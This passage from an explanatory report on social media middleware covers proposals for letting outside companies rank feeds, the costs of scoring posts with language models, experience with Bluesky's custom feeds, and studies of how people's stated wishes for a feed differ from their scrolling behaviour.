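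Fukuyama accepted that some middleware providers would promote fake news, and said he wanted only to reduce the platforms' power, not to clean up political debate. By that standard, middleware could succeed without making anyone's feed more accurate or pleasant, but it would fail if nearly everyone stayed with the platform's own ranking.

### How much the outsider decides

The most modest kind of middleware only labels posts. Fukuyama gave the example of NewsGuard, a browser plug-in that rates the credibility of more than 6,000 news sources. Labels don't have to change the order of the feed, so the platform keeps most of its power over what people see.

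Under Wolfram's main proposal, the platform would gather the posts and reduce each post and user to a set of numerical features. An outside "final ranking provider" would use these to order the posts, and the platform would display them in that order with advertisements. If the platform also passed on its predictions, a provider could give the user from the earlier example her weight of −1 for replies.

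Wolfram's alternative was a "constraint provider", which would set a rule for the platform's own ranking, such as showing equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning items. The platform would have to train a separate ranking system for each set of rules, and he expected this to be harder.

*Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) compares further designs. Its contributors include Fukuyama and Daphne Keller, a Stanford lawyer who used to work for Google.

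| Design | What the outsider supplies | Who handles the posts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | A rating or warning | The outsider sees the posts it labels | The order may not change |
| Constraints | A rule for the platform's ranking | The platform | Needs a separate ranking for each set of rules |
| Re-ranking batches | A new order for posts on their way to the app | The outsider sees each batch | Starts from the platform's selection |
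| Full ranking, outsider's servers | An order chosen from all available posts | The outsider copies the posts | Expensive, and may expose private posts |
| Full ranking, platform's servers | A ranking program | The platform | The platform must run outsiders' code safely |

These proposals also differ in what the platform would still remove for everyone. Wolfram thought the platform might ban only explicitly illegal content and leave the rest to the providers. Hogg and colleagues expect large platforms to keep removing threats and violent material as well. That seems necessary, because a filter that hides a woman's leaked home address from her doesn't hide it from a stalker.

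### Can a small company process that many posts?

Keller supported middleware but set out four problems that its advocates had to solve: processing the data, paying providers, covering the cost of moderation and protecting the privacy of users' friends.

People post perhaps 500 million items a day on X, according to Hogg and colleagues, or nearly 5,800 a second. A company replacing X's ranking would have to receive, store and index these posts so that it could choose among them in a fraction of a second. Hogg and colleagues think a small startup couldn't do this alone.

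Providers could share the work, as they do on Bluesky, where a few services collect and index the network's posts and smaller feed makers build on them. Jack Dorsey funded Bluesky when he ran Twitter, to create this sort of system for Twitter itself. The design works there for short posts on a much smaller network. Video is harder because YouTube's data is orders of magnitude larger. A provider could also limit itself to the accounts a user follows, or re-rank what the platform sends, but it would then be less able to find other posts.

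Cheaper language models do little to reduce the cost of storing and indexing posts. They make a much bigger difference to the cost of judging them. Suppose a provider could obtain X's whole candidate pool of about 1,700 posts and had a model score each one. As in the earlier estimate for browser extensions, allow 1,000 tokens for a post and its instructions, and add 10 for the model's answer. OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini in July 2024 at 15 cents per million tokens read and 60 cents per million written. One pool would then cost:

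- Reading: 1,700 × 1,000 × $0.15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.255
- Writing: 1,700 × 10 × $0.60 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.010
- Total: about 27 cents

Someone who opens the app five times a day and gets a new pool each time would cost the provider about $1.33 a day, or $40 a month. When Keller wrote in 2021, OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for its largest GPT-3 model, so a single pool would have cost about $100.

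The provider could save much more by reusing its results. Whether a post is a political quarrel doesn't depend on who is reading it, so the model needs to judge each post only once. The provider could then store the scores and apply each user's weights with simple arithmetic. At the same prices, scoring all 500 million daily posts on X would cost about $78,000 a day. That comes to $2.34 per user per month with a million users, or 23 cents with ten million. Images and videos would raise the cost, while sending the model many posts with one set of instructions would lower it.

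Getting the posts could cost far more than scoring them. In 2023, Twitter charged $100 for 10,000 posts, or one cent each. At that price, one pool would have cost $17, about 64 times as much as having the model score it.

### Who would pay?

Wolfram suggested that platforms pay providers a commission and argued that competition could increase total revenue by serving users and advertisers better. Fukuyama thought the government might have to require platforms to share their advertising revenue. He also acknowledged that the shortage of companies like NewsGuard might mean there wasn't enough demand.

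Meta's finances give a rough idea of how much money there is to share. At the end of 2023, about 3.19 billion people used at least one of its apps each day, so its advertising revenue for that year was roughly $3.40 a month per daily user. A 10% commission would bring a provider 34 cents per user each month, which would cover the estimated cost of scoring posts on X if the provider had ten million users, but not if it had one million. American users bring in much more than the world average, so a provider could start in the United States. It would still have to pay for staff, storage and access to posts.

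A commission would also give the provider a reason to keep people scrolling past advertisements. Hogg and colleagues warn that providers competing for "eyeballs" could reproduce the problems of the platforms they were meant to improve. Subscriptions avoid this, because the provider earns the same even if a subscriber closes the app after five minutes. But most people rarely change their default settings, let alone pay for different ones. Non-profits could rely on grants or donations, as Gobo and the social network Mastodon have done. Newspapers, churches and unions could also offer feeds to people who already trust them.

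Some providers might make money at other people's expense. Zuckerman and Brickman (2025), in *Improving Social Media with Middleware*, support middleware but object to how Grayjay, an app that combines videos from several platforms, treats creators. Grayjay blocks YouTube's advertisements, so those views earn nothing for YouTube or the creators who share its advertising revenue. YouTube's lawyers have sent Grayjay two cease-and-desist letters. Zuckerman and Brickman propose judging each tool by who gains and who loses, and they find that the original Block Party harmed almost nobody except harassers. A service that only reorders posts would also do well on this test, provided it leaves the advertisements in place.

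Legal risk makes these businesses harder to start. Zuckerman and Brickman say investors hesitate because a platform may block a new product or sue its maker out of business.

### Who would do the moderation?

When Keller wrote, Facebook employed tens of thousands of people to moderate posts in dozens of languages, which no small provider could match. She proposed that providers share a database of facts needed to judge posts, such as the translation of a risqué Brazilian song or the political meaning of shirt colours in Thailand. Each provider could then make its own decision about a post without paying separately for the same research.

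She also gave reasons to doubt that this would work. The line between fact and judgement is often unclear, and people keep inventing new slang. If the large platforms supplied most of the entries, the database would spread their views to every feed. A similar plan had also failed in the early 2000s, when the Internet Content Rating Association wanted to let people choose lists of websites to block or allow from curators they trusted, such as a church or Planned Parenthood. No curators came forward, because the work was hard, thankless and unpaid.

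Language models have eased this difficulty more than any of the others. They can translate the song and explain most of the slang for a fraction of a cent, so a provider no longer needs a large staff to make a first judgement. It would still need people to handle appeals, coordinated harassment and slang the model hasn't learned. Keller's worry about uniformity also remains, because if most providers relied on the same two or three models, their feeds could share blind spots even if their ranking weights differed.

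### What about friends' private posts?

Friends' consent is as much a problem for middleware as for other outside tools. Keller gives the example of a cousin who shares breastfeeding photos with a short list of friends. Fukuyama answered that middleware shouldn't see friends' private posts at all. This protects the cousin but leaves the provider with little to rank on Facebook. Keller cites research in which the average user had 328 friends, only about 54 of whom had public statuses. The problem was much smaller on Twitter, because only about 13% of posts were private.

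Asking each friend for permission would bring people a stream of requests from companies they had never heard of. A lawsuit after a leak would come too late to protect them. Keller also disliked having Facebook police its own competitors, and in 2021 she had seen no convincing technical solution.

The best option is to run the provider's program on the platform's computers, as Wolfram suggested. The program could then rank the cousin's photos without the provider seeing them. But the platform would have to stop outside code from leaking data, and it would become something like a cloud computing company for its rivals. Hogg and colleagues doubt that platforms would spend the money without a share of the revenue or a legal requirement. A provider that can't see the posts would also struggle to find out why its program had ranked one wrongly.

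Another option is to run a small language model on the user's own device, as Bouncer's local mode does. This works for re-ranking a batch of posts but not for searching a whole network, which no phone could store.

### Voluntary or compulsory access

Platforms sometimes give outside services access because it suits them. Hogg and colleagues point to Apple, which at first resisted outside apps on the iPhone but found that they made the phone more useful. Meta has connected Threads to Mastodon and similar networks. But a company can withdraw voluntary access when its interests change, as Twitter did in 2023.

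A law requiring platforms to give outside companies access would need detailed rules, because a platform could otherwise comply while charging more than anyone can pay. Zuckerman and Brickman would limit what large platforms charge to a reasonable multiple of their costs. If deleting an account costs the platform a hundredth of a cent, it couldn't charge an outside developer a dollar for the same request. They would also let users retrieve everything they are entitled to see, whether or not the platform's ranking would have shown it. That would overcome the main limit on browser extensions, which can only work with the posts a platform has chosen to show.

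American lawmakers have proposed something similar. The federal ACCESS Act, introduced in 2019, would have let people delegate their account settings and content moderation to an outside agent. New York's Senate Bill S6686 would have gone further by giving agents the right to read and change data, and it explicitly covered feeds and recommendations. Both bills appeared dormant by late 2024, according to Hogg and colleagues.

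Utah did pass a law, the Digital Choice Act, which was signed in March 2025 and was due to take effect on 1 July 2026. It requires social media companies to let people share their data and connections with other services through open protocols. This would make it easier to leave for a network with a better ranking, much as Masnick wanted. But the law deals mainly with moving a user's own data, and doesn't require Instagram to let an outside company rank the feed inside Instagram's app.

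Madhavi Singh, a competition scholar at Yale, thinks that even compulsory access wouldn't be enough. She argues in ProMarket that a platform would make its own ranking work more smoothly than its rivals' and set it as the default, and that many users would choose the familiar brand anyway. In *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware* (2025), she therefore calls for banning platforms from offering their own rankings and requiring them to give outside companies access on equal terms. She accepts that a few middleware companies might eventually dominate too, but cites the antitrust cases against AT&T and Microsoft to argue that even opening a market temporarily can lead to new technology. She also thinks that protecting privacy would require a data protection law as well as technical safeguards.

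Singh is probably right about defaults. But if the platform's ranking were banned, somebody would still have to set a default for people who don't choose a provider, and many users who like their present feed would lose it.

A ban would also be harder to defend in an American court. In 2021 Keller wrote that middleware didn't violate the First Amendment. After the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which recognised that curating a feed can be expression, Hogg and colleagues treated the question as open. Their best argument for compulsory access is that the platform can still offer its own ranking beside the others, which Singh's ban would prevent.

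## What has happened on Bluesky, where anyone can publish a feed?

Bluesky accepted outside rankings without being required to by any law or court. The company promised developers "an open marketplace of algorithms" in *Algorithmic choice*, and it launched custom feeds in May 2023, according to *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds* (2023). Fortune (2024) reported that there were around 25,000 custom feeds by February 2024, and there were more than 100,000 by September 2026. Most have hardly any readers, but a few have tens of thousands a day. The feed with the most likes runs on a gaming PC in somebody's living room.

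### How a custom feed reaches the reader

The creator of a custom feed, or a hosting service, runs it on a server. When a reader opens the feed in the Bluesky app:

1. Bluesky sends the feed's server a request that identifies the reader's account.
2. The server chooses some posts and returns an ordered list of their identifiers, without any text or pictures.
3. Bluesky looks up those posts and the app displays them in that order, leaving out any that moderation or the reader's own settings hide.

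Feeds are cheap to run because Bluesky stores and delivers the pictures and videos. A feed can find posts using Bluesky's live stream of public posts, likes and reposts.

The feed's server learns who is requesting the feed and when. It can look up whom that person follows and what they have posted and liked, because all of this is public on Bluesky, but it doesn't receive their direct messages. Some servers keep records. Spacecowboy, the hobbyist who built the most-liked feed, For You, explains in *Serving the For You feed* that its server logs which posts it has returned. Spacecowboy's 200-gigabyte log is therefore a partial record of what tens of thousands of people have seen.

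Feed creators have had much less information than Bluesky about what people read. Suppose a feed's server returns 30 posts and a reader likes one. The creator can see the like, but the reader might have found the post in a different feed. If she reads five posts with interest and likes none, the creator can't tell whether she read any or scrolled past all 30. Bluesky can, and it uses clicks and views to improve Discover, its own recommended feed.

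One creator told Zhou and colleagues that Bluesky had recently begun sending feed developers the same detailed data it uses for Discover, which "allows us to do real recommendation work". This helps the few people who write their own ranking software. Most creators use ready-made tools that show them little more than totals, such as how often people opened the feed.

### What people have built

Most custom feeds are simple. Greensky, a climate feed described on ketanjoshi.co, takes posts from people who have asked to join a list, keeps those that contain certain keywords and shows them in time order. Anyone can look up the accounts and keywords in a spreadsheet.

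Zhou and colleagues found that feeds like this are typical. They interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools, and in January 2026 they collected data on 88,302 feeds by 41,955 creators. Only about 15% of the feeds ordered posts by anything other than time. Of the 24 creators, 21 used a tool that someone else had built, and all but one relied on keywords. Earlier research they cite also found that keyword matching dominated, and that a single free tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of custom feeds in 2024. In practice, readers are mostly choosing between filters, and can find a gardening feed far more easily than a feed that gives replies less weight.

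Likes are the best public measure of a feed's popularity, since Bluesky doesn't reveal how many people open or pin a feed.

| Likes | Number of feeds | Share of all feeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,233 | 44.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 37,801 | 42.8% |
| 11 to 100 | 9,908 | 11.2% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 1,239 | 1.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 121 | 0.1% |

Likes undercount readers, so this is less of a failure than it looks. For You had about 72,000 daily readers in April 2026, while its website, *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky*, puts its total likes at "over 50K". Many feeds are also experiments or leftovers, because publishing one is free. About a quarter of the feeds contained no posts, and one creator recalled making and deleting feeds for the excitement of having control. A reader needs only a few feeds that suit her, and the 1,360 with more than 100 likes are a reasonable selection. She has less choice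 if she doesn't read English, because about half the feeds with any likes are in English.

### Two kinds of creator

Zhou and colleagues distinguish creators who provide a utility from those who build a community. The first kind set up a feed to deliver certain posts and then mostly leave it alone. One runs a news feed that gives people access to articles from publishers with paywalls.

Community builders treat the feed as a place where people meet. One compared the job to that of a librarian who keeps people from yelling and makes sure they put their books back. Another runs a board-game feed that includes posts from strangers who have never heard of it, so the regulars can welcome them. A third lets any reader add a post to the feed by replying to the post with a keyword.

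Of the 24 creators interviewed, 20 were community builders, but the data on all feeds suggest that community builders are unusual. In 67.5% of feeds, the creator had written none of the most recent posts (up to 500 per feed). In 78.8%, nobody who had liked the feed had liked or replied to any of those posts. Zhou and colleagues infer that most creators want to provide a utility. But many may have given up on building a community, since an abandoned community feed would produce the same numbers.

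In the median feed with an active creator, posts averaged about 12 likes, reposts and replies, compared with fewer than two in the median feed without one. The creators' work may explain part of this difference, but a lively topic also gives a creator more reason to post, and the count includes reactions from people who saw the post elsewhere on Bluesky.

Creators struggle to find readers for their feeds. Seven of them wanted Bluesky to do more to help people discover feeds. One complained that the app's "Feeds" tab shows new users the same top feeds as two years ago. Another had sent thousands of messages to recruit people and admitted that this wasn't sustainable.

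In March 2026 Bluesky introduced Attie, a separate app intended to make feeds easier to build. It runs on Anthropic's Claude and turns a description such as "electronic music and experimental sound from people in my network" into a working feed, The Next Web (2026) reported. Attie can also draw on what a person has posted and liked, according to Perez's *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*. This should help people like the creator in Zhou and colleagues' study who said they didn't understand their own keyword filter and tried not to touch it. But many Bluesky users were hostile. Within a day, Attie's account was the second most blocked on the network, according to MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app*. In September Attie was still in testing, and people couldn't open it from the main Bluesky app.

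### How many people read custom feeds?

Bluesky doesn't publish the share of its users who read custom feeds, so any figure is an estimate. Spacecowboy compares For You's 72,000 daily readers with the roughly one million people who like something on Bluesky each day, which gives a share of about 7%. But many people read without liking anything. The analytics company Similarweb put Bluesky's daily mobile users at about three million in July 2026, according to *Активна база користувачів Bluesky скорочується* (Сизов, 2026). Using that total, For You's share would be 2.4%.

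The other large feed with a published figure is MySky, whose developers report more than 60,000 daily users. If nobody used both, the two feeds together would reach between 4% and 13% of the people on Bluesky each day. Overlap would lower this estimate, and counting the thousands of smaller feeds would raise it. Some of those are very small. Greenwood and Garg (2026) report in *Paper Skygest* that the feed of that name, which recommends scientific papers that people in the reader's network have posted about, has just over 1,000 daily users.

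On a typical day, then, most people probably stay with the feeds Bluesky gives them. New users start with a following feed and Discover, according to *Taking control of your timeline*. Still, a few percent is a lot for a service that people must find and add themselves.

### MySky, a feed with every stage on show

MySky lets readers adjust each stage of the process that large platforms keep to themselves. Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge described earlier, and Renée DiResta, a contributor to the 2024 middleware report, introduced it to a wider audience in DiResta and Kramer's *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (2026). The settings panel pictured there looks like this:

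| Stage | What the reader can set | Values shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | How far back to look | 7 days |
| Sources | Posts from accounts she follows | 30% |
| Sources | Posts those accounts have liked | 20% |
| Sources | Authors and topics she has liked | 25% |
| Sources | Popular posts | 25% |
| Ranking | Engaging | 0.50 |
| Ranking | Constructive | 0.50 |
| Ranking | Politics | 1.0 |
| Diversity | Penalties for repeated authors and repeated topics | No numbers shown |

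The four percentages add up to 100, so raising one lowers the others. "Engaging" is predicted engagement, while "Constructive" measures qualities such as reasoned argument, personal experience, curiosity and respect. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026), an angry post can still score well if it helps people relate to each other across a disagreement.

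Suppose MySky scores the stranger's political quarrel 0.9 for engagement and 0.1 for constructiveness, and the friend's holiday photos 0.5 and 0.4. With both weights at 0.5 and the other settings ignored, the quarrel ranks above the photos, 0.50 to 0.45. If the reader cuts the engagement weight to 0.2, the photos rank higher, 0.30 to 0.23. The notice about the road closure may rank low in both cases, since it isn't engaging and makes little argument.

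This comes close to what the user in the earlier example wanted, but she still can't give replies a weight of −1, because the panel combines likes, shares and comments in a single slider. The software is public, so she could do this by running her own copy. In *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* (2026), Stray invites other developers to "steal our algorithm".

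MySky also has a "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel, which shows where each post came from and how much each part of the ranking contributed to its position, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*. Readers can check whether moving a slider had any effect, which users of Instagram or TikTok can't easily do.

The 60,000 daily users include anyone who opens the feed and leaves the settings alone, so they don't necessarily want sliders. For You's popularity suggests that many people would rather have a good ranking that needs no adjusting. The feed finds people who liked the same posts as the reader and shows her what else they have liked recently. An option called Turbo can mix in posts from accounts she follows or filter out politics, but the basic feed needs only her likes. Zhou and colleagues note that the most popular custom feed resembles the personalised feeds that Bluesky was supposed to offer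 an alternative to. But readers choose For You themselves and can replace it.

Popularity is only indirect evidence of quality. For You's website quotes a reader who finds it "way way better" than Discover, but a feed's own website will naturally feature flattering quotes. Zhou and colleagues say that custom feeds recommend posts less well than commercial ones, but they didn't test this or interview readers. In one of Spacecowboy's experiments, which lasted over a month, readers who received a new version of For You pressed "show less" 5.2% less often and "show more" 5.7% more often. So an amateur can improve a ranking by the same methods as a large company, though this test didn't compare For You with Discover.

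### Who pays for the servers?

For You costs about $30 a month to run, or 0.04 cents per daily reader. Electricity accounts for $20 of the total. The earlier estimate for scoring X's posts with a language model was 23 cents per user per month, even with ten million users. For You is much cheaper because it only compares people's likes, without analysing the content of posts.

MySky analyses posts, and running the full system costs thousands of dollars a month, according to AT Protocol. Even $6,000 a month would be only 10 cents per daily user. Neither figure includes the developers' time.

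The people who make feed-building tools have a harder time, because they pay to host thousands of other people's feeds. One told Zhou and colleagues that donations from about 150 people had covered most of the server costs until growth surged around the US elections. Bluesky had contributed one grant of $1,000. In March 2026, SkyFeed's developer announced that the service was struggling. The next month, its competitor Graze began a joint fundraising appeal with SkyFeed and a third tool, Bluesky Feed Creator.

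Graze has tried hardest to turn custom feeds into a business. It lets people build feeds in a visual editor and sell advertising in them at a price they set. One of the largest news feeds on Bluesky sells ads this way. Ads make up about 2% of its posts, and each carries a hashtag that readers can mute to hide them. The creator estimated earning $2,000 to $3,000 in a year, which is too little to live on, and gave about half of it to other developers.

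Other creators objected to making money from other people's artwork and writing. One also doubted that simple feeds could make money from advertisements, because people would just build the same feed without them.

In August 2026 Graze announced that it was joining Flipboard, which makes an app for reading news and social media. Graze had delivered 41 billion posts to 12 million people in 21 months, according to its *Better, Together* (2026), but its small team had struggled with the other work of running a company. (The 12 million is a running total, so it would include someone who opened one feed once.) Flipboard plans to build Graze's technology into its own platform, Cook (2026) reports in *Flipboard acquires Portland startup Graze in bid to ‘re-orient the attention economy’*. The most commercial of the three tools stayed independent for less than two years, which is a discouraging sign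 for independent feeds, though it doesn't prove that they can't make money.

### Who has the power now?

Bluesky still has most of the power over feeds. The company held 98.9% of users' data on its own servers in 2024, according to earlier research that Zhou and colleagues cite. It also decides which feeds new users start with, which ones appear in the "Feeds" tab and how much data feed creators receive. Makers of feed-building tools such as SkyFeed have power too. If SkyFeed had shut down in 2024, most custom feeds would have stopped working until their creators rebuilt them elsewhere.

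Feed creators have less power than either, but they face less scrutiny. One interviewed creator turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another pointed out that a creator could secretly sell a popular feed to someone with a political agenda. Publishing a feed's rules would help readers notice such changes, but it would also let spammers see which keywords to put in their posts. Zhou and colleagues suggest showing readers examples of posts that the feed includes and leaves out.

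These are real weaknesses, but a bad feed on Bluesky is much easier to escape than a bad feed on X. A reader who dislikes how a custom feed has changed can remove it and keep all her contacts, and a competitor can often copy a simple feed in an afternoon. Bluesky's control of the defaults matters more, because it affects the many people who never look for another feed.

Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, divides power differently from Bluesky. People join a server whose administrators set the moderation rules, and they can filter their own timelines, but Zhou and colleagues note that Mastodon doesn't support shared feeds built by third parties. Mastodon users depend less on one company but have to do more of the filtering themselves. *Taking control of your timeline* argues that the two approaches are compatible and calls it surprising that no platform has combined them.

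### Would it work on a much larger platform?

Feed choice hasn't been enough to keep people on Bluesky. The network had 48.0 million accounts on 2 December 2026, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky statistics*, but Similarweb's estimate of monthly mobile users fell from about 22.1 million in late 2024 to 10.7 million in the spring of 2026. Many of those who left had probably joined in anger at X after the 2024 US election, so the decline is weak evidence about custom feeds. Dina (2026) reported in *Bluesky launches group chats and pivots to communities as growth stalls* that Bluesky added group chats in June 2026 and began building communities like Reddit's. These changes suit the creators who already run their feeds as meeting places.

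The technical success may not carry over either. Bluesky users have published 3.48 billion posts in total, about as many as X receives in a week if the estimate of 500 million a day is right. Bluesky's posts are also public, so feed creators don't have to deal with friends' private posts. And people who joined a small network that advertises choice are probably more willing to try an unfamiliar feed than the average Instagram user.

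Running a custom feed would be easier in one respect on a larger platform, because even a small share of its users could support a business. A feed that attracted 2% of the people who used Meta's apps each day in late 2023 would have about 64 million readers. The 10% advertising commission considered earlier would then bring in nearly $22 million a month, which would pay for the staff and servers that hobbyists on Bluesky mostly provide for free. An audience that large would also make the feed far more tempting to spammers, and to anyone who wanted to buy it and quietly change what it shows.

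## Can people say what they want from a feed?

The most-liked custom feed on Bluesky is based on readers' likes and needs no instructions. The case for giving people more control assumes that they can get a better feed than this by saying what they want. It also assumes that their stated wishes differ from their behaviour and should override it.

### A model with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled how users' behaviour can differ from their wishes. The user in their model has an impulsive self, which reacts to the post on the screen, and a reflective self, which judges whether the visit is worth the time. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stop.

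Four numbers determine how a visit goes:

- v is what a post is worth to her reflective self, on average, while she is still interested.
- W is what she could have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each post, that she is still interested. Once she isn't, further posts are worth nothing to her.
- p is the chance that a post appeals to her impulsive self, a quality the paper calls "moreishness".

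On average, the length of a visit and its value to her reflective self are:

posts seen = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net value = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

The first term on each line covers the posts she sees while she is still interested. The second covers the posts she scrolls through afterwards, each of which costs her W. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1:

| Feed | q | p | Posts seen | Net value |
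|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More compulsive | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| As compulsive as she will tolerate | 0.90 | about 0.91 | 20 | 0 |
| More interesting | about 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

The "more compulsive" and "more interesting" feeds both keep her for 14 posts, so a company that measures only the length of visits can't tell them apart. If p rises above about 0.91, a visit leaves her worse off overall and she stops coming. The model could therefore explain why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

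The company in this model wants to please its users, but it takes long visits as a sign that they are happy. A browser extension that re-ranked posts based on its user's clicks would go wrong in the same way.

A higher p isn't always bad, because the posts that keep people scrolling may also be more enjoyable. If raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raised v from 2 to 2.2, the net value of a visit would rise from 10 to 11. The model also assumes that the reflective self is right, and it can't measure how often the two selves disagree in real life.

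### How far use and wishes diverge

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tested whether people's scrolling matches their wishes. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements. An app on participants' phones recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants, chosen at random, could also use the app to set daily time limits for the following day. Of these, 89% set limits without being paid to, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which they would have little reason to do if their scrolling already matched their wishes.

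The researchers paid another randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes less a day while the payments lasted. Six weeks after the payments stopped, it was still using them 12 minutes less a day than people who had not been paid, which suggests that part of the original use was habit.

A later summary, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), combines these results with an economic model and attributes 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. The amount varied widely between participants. It was less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how long they spent on their phones.

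The time limits might have had less effect in ordinary life, because the researchers guided participants through choosing limits that matched their ideal use. The experiment also measured only time, and someone may want to spend half an hour less on her feed without wanting to change what it shows her.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users about individual tweets. In February 2023, they collected two sets for each person: the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

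Overall, people in the study rated the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose very slightly higher than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political camps (by 0.24).

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. Nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's timeline. The user in the earlier example, who is tired of political quarrels, may therefore be tired mainly of the ones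 that insult people like her. The result may depend on the tweets available, since the researchers had only about 20 per person to choose from. People might welcome civil posts from opponents if they saw more of them.

### What people ask for when they design a feed

It is easier to rate a tweet on the screen than to describe in advance the tweets you want to see. Four projects have tested the harder task. In *Bonsai*, a Princeton team had people describe a feed in their own words, and *Social Media Feed Elicitation* compared such descriptions with the results of an interview. Kolluri and colleagues gave people a list of 78 values. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan gave people buttons, filters and weights to use while reading a live Bluesky feed.

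| Study | Who took part | Time | Were they pleased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bonsai* | 15 Bluesky users, nearly all academics | About 11 days | Nine were; six stopped using or replaced their first feed |
| Kolluri and colleagues | 12 interviewees | 30 to 45 minutes | Most liked the control |
| Kolluri and colleagues | 257 X users | Ten minutes of re-ranking | The study recorded their choices, not their satisfaction |
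| *Pilot*, first study | 7 people | One hour | All felt they had more say than on their usual platforms |
| *Pilot*, second study | 10 people | 75 minutes | Opinions differed on which of three versions was best |
| *Social Media Feed Elicitation* | 400 Americans | About 40 minutes | About half of those interviewed preferred the resulting feed to the one from their own description |

Most requests in *Bonsai* began with topics. Of the 36 feeds people built, 20 combined several subjects and 16 had a narrower focus, such as college basketball. People also excluded something from 15 feeds, named preferred formats in 23 (links to computer code, for example) and limited the language or region in 14. One participant wanted to see researchers' papers without their political posts, which following or unfollowing them can't achieve. Another was glad to like a post without worrying that this would bring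 more of the same. The software followed these requests fairly well. In a sample of posts the team checked, reviewers judged 70% relevant and said that 7% should have been excluded.

In the experiment by Kolluri and colleagues, 44 of the 257 people could choose from all 78 values, and they set about half of those values on average. They most often asked to see more of "Knowledge, informativeness" (72%), followed by "Usefulness" (57%) and "Wisdom" (55%). They most often asked to see less of "Spam, Reposts, Bots" and "Collectivism". Because these are respectable answers, people may have been describing the readers they would like to be.

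People's answers also depended on which values they were offered. Those who chose from a short list that included "Equality" gave it an average weight of 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.07 among those who had the full list. The researchers suggest that people with the full list could express the same wish more precisely through values such as "Broadminded". If so, a platform that offers only a few sliders will record preferences that its users would have expressed differently with more options. Ten of the 12 interviewees preferred the full list. Seeing "obedient" on it made one of them think of "trad wife" videos and realise that they didn't want to see them.

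### Vague wishes

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* tested whether questions can draw out wishes that people forget to mention. All 400 participants first wrote a description of a feed. Half then answered questions from a language model about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities they wanted in a post. The other half received written advice on the same points and wrote a second description. Everyone then compared the feed from their first description with the feed from their second attempt.

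After the interview, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the old one and 23% had no preference. With written advice alone, 33% preferred the new feed, 28% preferred the old one and 37% had no preference, so the advice made little difference. The interview often helped through obvious questions. One person had requested news about "my community" and, when the model asked where that was, answered northeast Ohio. People liked 56% of the posts in the feeds based on their interviews, compared with 50% in the feeds based on their first descriptions.

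The interview took longer than writing a second description, but participants reported about the same mental effort and slightly less frustration. Some complained that the model was slow to reply. Its questions could also call for too much detail. One Star Wars fan got more Star Wars posts from the first description, because the extra requirements had diluted the main one. These results show that help makes a description better, but not that the resulting feed would be better than Instagram's, because nobody compared the two.

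Buttons save people from having to find words, but the software then has to infer their reasons. In the second *Pilot* study, someone pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design. Keywords can fail to capture a topic. A participant who wanted new papers in quantum physics pointed out that no such paper would contain the words "quantum physics". In the first study, a participant who wanted less politics couldn't find keywords that covered it and settled for lowering the priority of particular authors.

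The most expressive version of *Pilot* put clickable topics inside each post. On a post about podcasts and Elon Musk, for example, a reader could ask for more of one topic and less of the other. But even this version gave readers no direct way to make requests about the feed as a whole. Six of the ten participants wanted more variety or balance, and one wanted about 10% of the feed to ignore their instructions.

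Some wishes are hard to describe. A *Bonsai* user tried to ask for posts that suited their sense of humour and found it "pretty hard to do". Others knew what they wanted but felt uncomfortable writing it down. One wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was "wrong" to say so when other people had to live through it.

### How much work people will do

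Starting a feed in *Bonsai* was easy. One experienced builder said it produced a nearly finished feed in five minutes, a job that would otherwise have taken hours. Participants were less keen to improve the feed afterwards, and one wanted more control but also "to continue to be lazy". Four of the 15 put in considerable effort and thought it worthwhile, while five made a few edits and stopped once the feed was good enough. The other six found that their first feed didn't meet their expectations.

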